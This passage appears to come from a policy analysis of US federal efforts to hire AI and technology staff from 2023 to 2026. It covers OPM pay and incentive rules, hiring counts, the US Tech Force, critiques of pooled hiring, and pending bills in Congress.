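Since 13 February 2026, agencies have been able to approve their own waivers for recruitment and relocation incentives if they document a critical need, such as a project or new law that depends on the employee's skills. OPM's *Recruitment and Relocation Incentive Waivers* (2025) also removed the six-month minimum service period for recruitment incentives, so an agency can now offer one to a summer intern. Retention incentives above the normal limits still need OPM's approval because the law does not let OPM delegate that power.

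OPM had proposed the change in November 2023, two weeks after Biden's order, and took more than two years to finish it. During that time agencies rarely asked for waivers. OPM (2025) counted eight approvals for relocation and retention incentives across the government in fiscal 2024. OPM took the small number of requests as a sign that agencies were using waivers strategically, but it could equally mean that many agencies found asking too much trouble.

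One agency objected that OPM should reserve the new power for agencies with documented critical needs, so that "we aren't competing with everyone". OPM replied that each agency is the best judge of its own needs. The objection has some merit for AI hiring, because many agencies are looking for the same few kinds of engineer. Larger incentives may attract people who would otherwise have stayed in the private sector, but they may also just raise what agencies pay to outbid one another.

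### What OPM asked Congress for

These measures do not close the pay gap with private employers, and the AI and Tech Talent Task Force had admitted that the government could not match private pay. In *Civil Service Modernization Legislation for Cyber Workforce Positions* (2024), OPM asked Congress for higher pay limits. Its definition of cyber positions covered information technology generally, and some provisions extended to all science and engineering jobs.

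OPM wanted to raise the ceiling on special rates for technical staff from $183,500 to $212,100, in 2023 figures. It also sought authority to create new pay systems for the cyber workforce, with salaries up to the Vice President's salary of $272,100, or up to $353,400 for the most critical jobs. The limit on student loan repayments would rise to $40,000 a year and $100,000 in total, and the minimum service would fall to one year. Employees with scarce skills could receive a new incentive of up to 25 percent of salary, which would not count toward the cap on total pay.

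The argument was partly about fairness among agencies. DHS already had its own pay system for cybersecurity staff, and Ahuja had told lawmakers that agencies were often "competing with ourselves". But DHS's experience suggests that higher pay alone is not enough. DHS took seven years to set up the system and then fell behind its goal of 150 hires by the end of fiscal 2022, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pitches Congress on a federal cyber workforce revamp* (2024).

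In March 2024 the proposal had no sponsor in Congress. OPM tried again that May, when Shriver (2024), in *Shriver Written Testimony*, asked a House committee for the new skills incentive and named AI professionals among the people it would help. Congress has not raised the ceiling on special rates or adopted OPM's request to raise the number of jobs eligible for critical position pay from 800 to 2,000. Critical position pay is for people with an extremely high level of expertise in jobs critical to an agency's mission.

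OPM got part of what it wanted on critical pay without Congress. In 2006, President George W. Bush had delegated to OPM's director the power to approve critical pay above level I of the Executive Schedule, although OPM's proposal said that such pay needed the President's approval. OPM wrote the delegation into its rules only in August 2026, with *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026). The rule also made level I, now $253,100, the normal maximum. Most critical jobs had previously been limited to level II, a restriction that Ahuja's guidance left out.

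Few agencies had used critical pay before the change. In 2025 OPM had authorized it for 65 positions, but agencies used it for only 25 people. In May 2026 Trump reserved up to 400 of the 800 positions for staff who work on national security investments, at salaries of up to $400,000. If OPM authorizes all 400 and keeps the 65 existing authorizations, 335 positions remain for AI engineers and all other experts across the government.

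## What the records show about use and results

The best evidence on the AI direct hire authority would be a count of personnel records with its code, BAJ, but no such count is public. OPM did not require agencies to report regularly on their use of the authority, and OPM's direct hire page gives no usage figures. The public evidence is less direct, and most of it covers AI hires or vacancies of every kind.

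### The official counts

The AI and Tech Talent Task Force published the most detailed count of hires in its April 2024 report. In the five months after Biden signed the order, agencies hired more than 150 people for AI and AI-enabling roles through their own recruiting. Technology fellowships and the White House's U.S. Digital Service added 22 more. Two later announcements gave updated totals without a breakdown.

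| Count published | People hired since 30 October 2023 | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 (hires to 31 March) | More than 172 | AI and Tech Talent Task Force |
| 26 July 2024 | More than 200 | White House |
| 12 November 2024 | More than 250 | OPM |

The July figure is from Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts*. The November figure, from an OPM fact sheet (2024), is the last official count of the surge.

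Hiring seems to have slowed after March 2024. The Task Force expected the fellowships and the Digital Service to bring in 72 more people by the end of August, which alone would have raised the total to about 244. Since OPM reported only "over 250" in November, either those programs fell short or agencies hired few other AI staff. The comparison is rough, because OPM counted "AI practitioners" and may have meant a narrower group. Still, agencies had told the Task Force they planned to hire more than 500 people through fiscal 2025 and needed over 350 beyond that.

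Agencies reported these numbers themselves, and the totals exclude the Defense Department, which planned to hire over 2,500 AI and AI-enabling staff by fiscal 2024 and over 9,000 by fiscal 2025. Its plans are much larger than other agencies', possibly because it used a broader definition of AI staff.

The Task Force also reported that about 30 percent of AI job announcements since the order had used direct hire. This is the closest thing to an official usage figure, but it covers direct hire authorities in general, including the older one for data scientists. It also counts announcements, and one announcement may lead to several hires or none.

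The Task Force's main example was the AI Corps at DHS, which was using direct hire to recruit 50 technologists for work on border security, air travel, cyber defense and combating child sexual exploitation. In April 2024, the Task Force called the corps one of the most successful uses of direct hire. According to Government Executive, DHS began the corps in June, so it was still largely a plan when the Task Force praised it.

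### A staff survey and an audit

For the same report, the Task Force surveyed 161 federal employees in 36 agencies. More than half thought their organization lacked the right positions to build, manage or buy AI. About half said they had no access to the data, software or computing power needed to build, test or audit AI, and about half said there was no clear process for requesting these resources.

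The percentages are only a rough guide because there were fewer than five respondents per agency on average, and there is no published account of how the Task Force chose them. The answers about equipment are still useful because they point to a problem that faster hiring cannot solve, since machine learning engineers cannot accomplish much without data or computing power. The Task Force did not publish a repeat survey that could show whether either problem eased.

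In a September 2024 audit, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined whether agencies had carried out 13 of the order's requirements, seven of them about AI staffing. GAO compared agencies' documents with each requirement, interviewed officials and rated all 13 "fully implemented". Some requirements were easy to meet. For example, a board that funds technology projects only had to consider giving priority to AI, and GAO accepted officials' account that members had discussed the idea at two meetings.

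The audit is good evidence that OPM completed the four tasks GAO checked: the hiring review, the decision on excepted-service appointments, the pooled hiring action and the pay guidance. GAO did not measure whether agencies then hired more people or hired them faster.

### Ten years of job postings

Job advertisements provide a longer record that does not depend on what agencies choose to report. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) draws on more than 165,000 USAJOBS announcements from January 2016 to March 2026 in seven job series, including the four that Biden's order named. The researcher picked out about 56,000 technical jobs using a list of keywords that a language model drafted and she revised. Just over 1,600 of these jobs, a little under 3 percent, mentioned AI.

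The number of AI job listings rose from zero in 2016 to 184 in 2021 and 318 in 2024, when they made up about 8 percent of technical listings. The monthly average then fell from 26 in 2024 to about 11 between January 2025 and March 2026, a period in which Brookings found 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. The later count may use a slightly narrower definition.

Nearly 33 percent of the AI listings used some form of expedited hiring, compared with 17 percent of other technical listings. These percentages cover the whole decade, and as many as three-quarters of the AI listings appeared before 2024. The figures therefore don't show whether agencies used expedited hiring more often after OPM's December 2023 memo than before it.

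The method misses some AI jobs. The seven series leave out lawyers, economists and recruiters, and Brookings noticed that some recent postings for jobs meant to speed up AI adoption never mention AI.

Brookings also interviewed 11 current and former federal employees, who described the lack of promotion prospects as a bigger problem than pay. Technologists who want to advance often have to move sideways to another agency or leave. The sample is small, but if the interviewees are right, the recruitment incentives in OPM's pay guidance address the smaller problem.

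### Why the effect of the authorities is hard to isolate

OPM gave the AI authority to every agency on the same day, so there is no group of similar agencies without it to compare against. Hiring conditions were also changing. Biden had made AI hiring a priority, his staff had opened a single website for applicants, and layoffs at technology companies in 2023 had put more candidates on the market. In the month after the order, AI applications to the technology talent programs rose by an average of 288 percent, according to the Task Force. OPM had not yet authorized direct hire, so the authority cannot have caused that increase. The Task Force also credited more than a hundred hires to one job fair in fall 2023, where 32 agencies advertised about 100 technology jobs.

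A fair test would compare appointments under the BAJ code with similar jobs that agencies filled by ordinary competition, measuring how long each hire took and how well the employees performed. OPM has the codes to begin such a study. To test the pay tools, OPM would also need to know which AI employees received incentives and whether they would have joined without them. No figures on AI incentives are public.

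### After 20 January 2025

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order and froze most civilian hiring. The freeze lasted until October 2025, when he replaced it with the system of strategic hiring committees. By December the government had lost more than 300,000 employees that year, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative*.

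Recently recruited AI specialists were unusually exposed to the cuts because agencies can dismiss employees on probation more easily than others. OPM had issued the AI authority on 29 December 2023, so nearly all the newcomers to government hired through it were still in their one-year probation when Trump took office. Brookings could not establish how many of the new AI staff lost their jobs for this reason, but public reporting documents departures from the U.S. Digital Service. The General Services Administration also closed 18F, its in-house technology team, in March 2025.

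Some of the people recruited in 2024 stayed. The U.S. Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for early-career technologists that was part of the surge, graduated its largest class in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). Most of that class probably started in 2024, given the fellowship's length.

OPM's hiring and pay tools also remained in place. Hinton's reminder to agencies on 17 December 2025 covered the pay flexibilities and the direct hire authorities, including the one for AI. OPM still listed the AI authority in July 2026.

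Advertised AI jobs dropped by more than half while the direct hire authority and the pay tools remained available. Agencies evidently hire few AI staff if they lack permission or money to fill the jobs, even when the procedure is easy. Before the 2024 election, Jennifer Anastasoff, a co-founder of the nonprofit Tech Talent Project, told Government Executive that repealing the order's hiring section would matter because it helps to have a president say that such hiring is important.

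### The US Tech Force

On 15 December 2025, OPM launched the US Tech Force, which planned to recruit about 1,000 technologists a year, mostly early in their careers, to work in agencies for up to two years. They would work on software, AI, data and cybersecurity. About thirty companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, agreed to help with training, nominate experienced managers or consider participants for jobs afterward.

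OPM recruits and assesses candidates for the US Tech Force, and each agency then chooses, appoints and pays its own hires. Appointments are made under Schedule A, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the Institute for Law and AI. The program therefore does not depend on the AI direct hire authority.

Kupor told reporters that most Tech Force participants would enter at GS-13 or GS-14, with salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000. SiliconANGLE's *Trump is recruiting tech personnel for government Tech Force* (2025) gave a range of $150,000 to $200,000, but Kupor's range is more plausible because $200,000 would exceed the 2026 ceiling on General Schedule salaries.

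OPM originally aimed to hire 1,000 people by the end of March 2026 but missed that date by a wide margin. According to *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026), a memo of 2 June, agencies could hire from technology lists containing 1,829 assessed candidates. Only 911 of them were in Tech Force pools: 431 software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts. The rest were 549 people from a cybersecurity scholarship program and 369 other IT specialists.

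Far fewer people had started work, as the figures in FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) make clear:

| 2026 | Tech Force candidates available | Hired | Started work |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | No figure | About 200 | 10 |
| June | 911 | No figure | About 60 |
| 17 November | No figure | No figure | About 500 |

Kupor gave the November figure at a conference, and Robles (2026) reported the same number in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*. The figure is half the original goal. An OPM spokesperson told FedScoop that the program would reach 1,000.

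The Tech Force figure of five hundred people in eleven months is still about twice what the AI talent surge recorded in its first year, but the two programs counted different things. The surge counted AI and AI-enabling roles, which could include lawyers and policy staff, while the Tech Force counts engineers whether or not they work on AI. LawAI observed that the Tech Force concentrates on modernizing government systems and does not list evaluating advanced AI models among its projects. Even at full size, it would therefore do less for regulating AI, the surge's second purpose, than for using AI in government.

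Two officials described problems that slowed the Tech Force. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that onboarding took a long time even once candidates were available. In August, Pete Waterman, who directs the government's security authorization program for cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult. He was temporarily placed on leave over the post. OPM had kept that preference in place for the Tech Force's technical jobs by using Schedule A instead of direct hire.

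### The case for pooled hiring, and the doubts

Biden's order had also called for pooled hiring. OPM responded in January 2024 with a joint announcement for data scientists. Ten experts from nine agencies decided what skills the job required and how to test them. GAO accepted the announcement as meeting the order's requirement. Neither GAO nor OPM's November 2024 fact sheet gave the number of people agencies hired from the resulting list.

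The Tech Force applies the same idea to more occupations and on a larger scale. Its software engineering candidates, for example, take an outside technical test and then go through a résumé review and interviews before any agency sees them. Kupor argued that pooling saves agencies from recruiting separately for the same job and lets them choose from people who have already passed an assessment. He told agencies to check the existing lists before advertising a matching job.

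OPM has since set a target for agencies to make at least 60 percent of their outside selections for competitive-service jobs from shared certificates in fiscal 2027 (Kupor, 2026, *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans*). Agencies should also reserve positions and money for technology staff. As worded, the target may not count Tech Force appointments, because they are in the excepted service.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) supports pooled hiring but expects earlier problems to recur. *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, an FAS paper from spring 2026, draws on its author's experience at the White House budget office under Biden. Pooling had sometimes worked well. OPM and seven agencies hired about 5,000 people for infrastructure programs, and the Agriculture Department filled 39 human resources jobs from a single list. But agencies often distrusted assessments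 they had not run and screened the candidates again. Some asked for a pool and then hired slowly or not at all, and candidates' eligibility expired before anyone made them an offer. Many hiring managers never learned that a list existed because the hiring software did not notify them.

FAS's main criticism is that agencies share a single list from OPM but then hold their own interviews and make offers on their own schedules. It proposes that agencies interview on the same days and make offers within 48 hours. It would also require them to commit funded positions before OPM starts recruiting. OPM's July 2026 guidance partly addresses this by asking agencies to reserve positions and forecast hiring. FAS also warned that early success under close White House attention would not prove that the system works without that attention.

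LawAI was more concerned about money and competition between agencies. Congress gave the Tech Force no dedicated funding, so each agency must pay salaries from its own budget, and better-known agencies may take the strongest candidates. LawAI pointed to the Presidential Management Fellows program, in which OPM also chose finalists and left the hiring to agencies. Over the ten years before the program ended in 2025, on average half the finalists never got a federal job. Likely reasons include the $8,000 fee that agencies paid OPM for each hire and long waits. LawAI suggested matching candidates to agencies with a system like the one that matches new doctors to American hospitals, and using interim security clearances so people can start sooner.

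The Tech Force's slow start supports both sets of doubts, although the rise from 60 to 500 people between June and November suggests that agencies can use a shared list of candidates when OPM pushes them. The share of candidates who eventually get jobs would be a better measure than the total, but OPM has not published that share.

### The bills in Congress

The AI Talent Act would put some of these hiring arrangements into law. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced it with two Republicans and another Democrat as *H.R. 6573* (2025) on 10 December 2025, five days before the Tech Force launch. Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted also sponsored the legislation, according to Jacobs' office (*Reps. Jacobs, Obernolte, Fallon, Brown and Sens. Kim, Husted Lead Bipartisan*, 2025). The bill would create specialist teams in agencies to recruit and assess technical staff. It would also set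 up a central team at OPM to lead pooled hiring and train agencies' HR staff, as FedScoop reported.

The House sent the AI Talent Act to its Oversight Committee the day the bill was introduced. In June 2026, the bill's page on wtfvote.us showed no later action. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

*Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a newer House bill that would give federal technology fellows a faster route into permanent jobs when their fellowships end. Agencies can already use the 2023 direct hire authority to move fellows into permanent jobs if their work meets OPM's definition of AI, but that authority expires at the end of December 2028. A Tech Force engineer who began a two-year term in November 2026 will finish in November 2028, leaving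 little time to use the authority.
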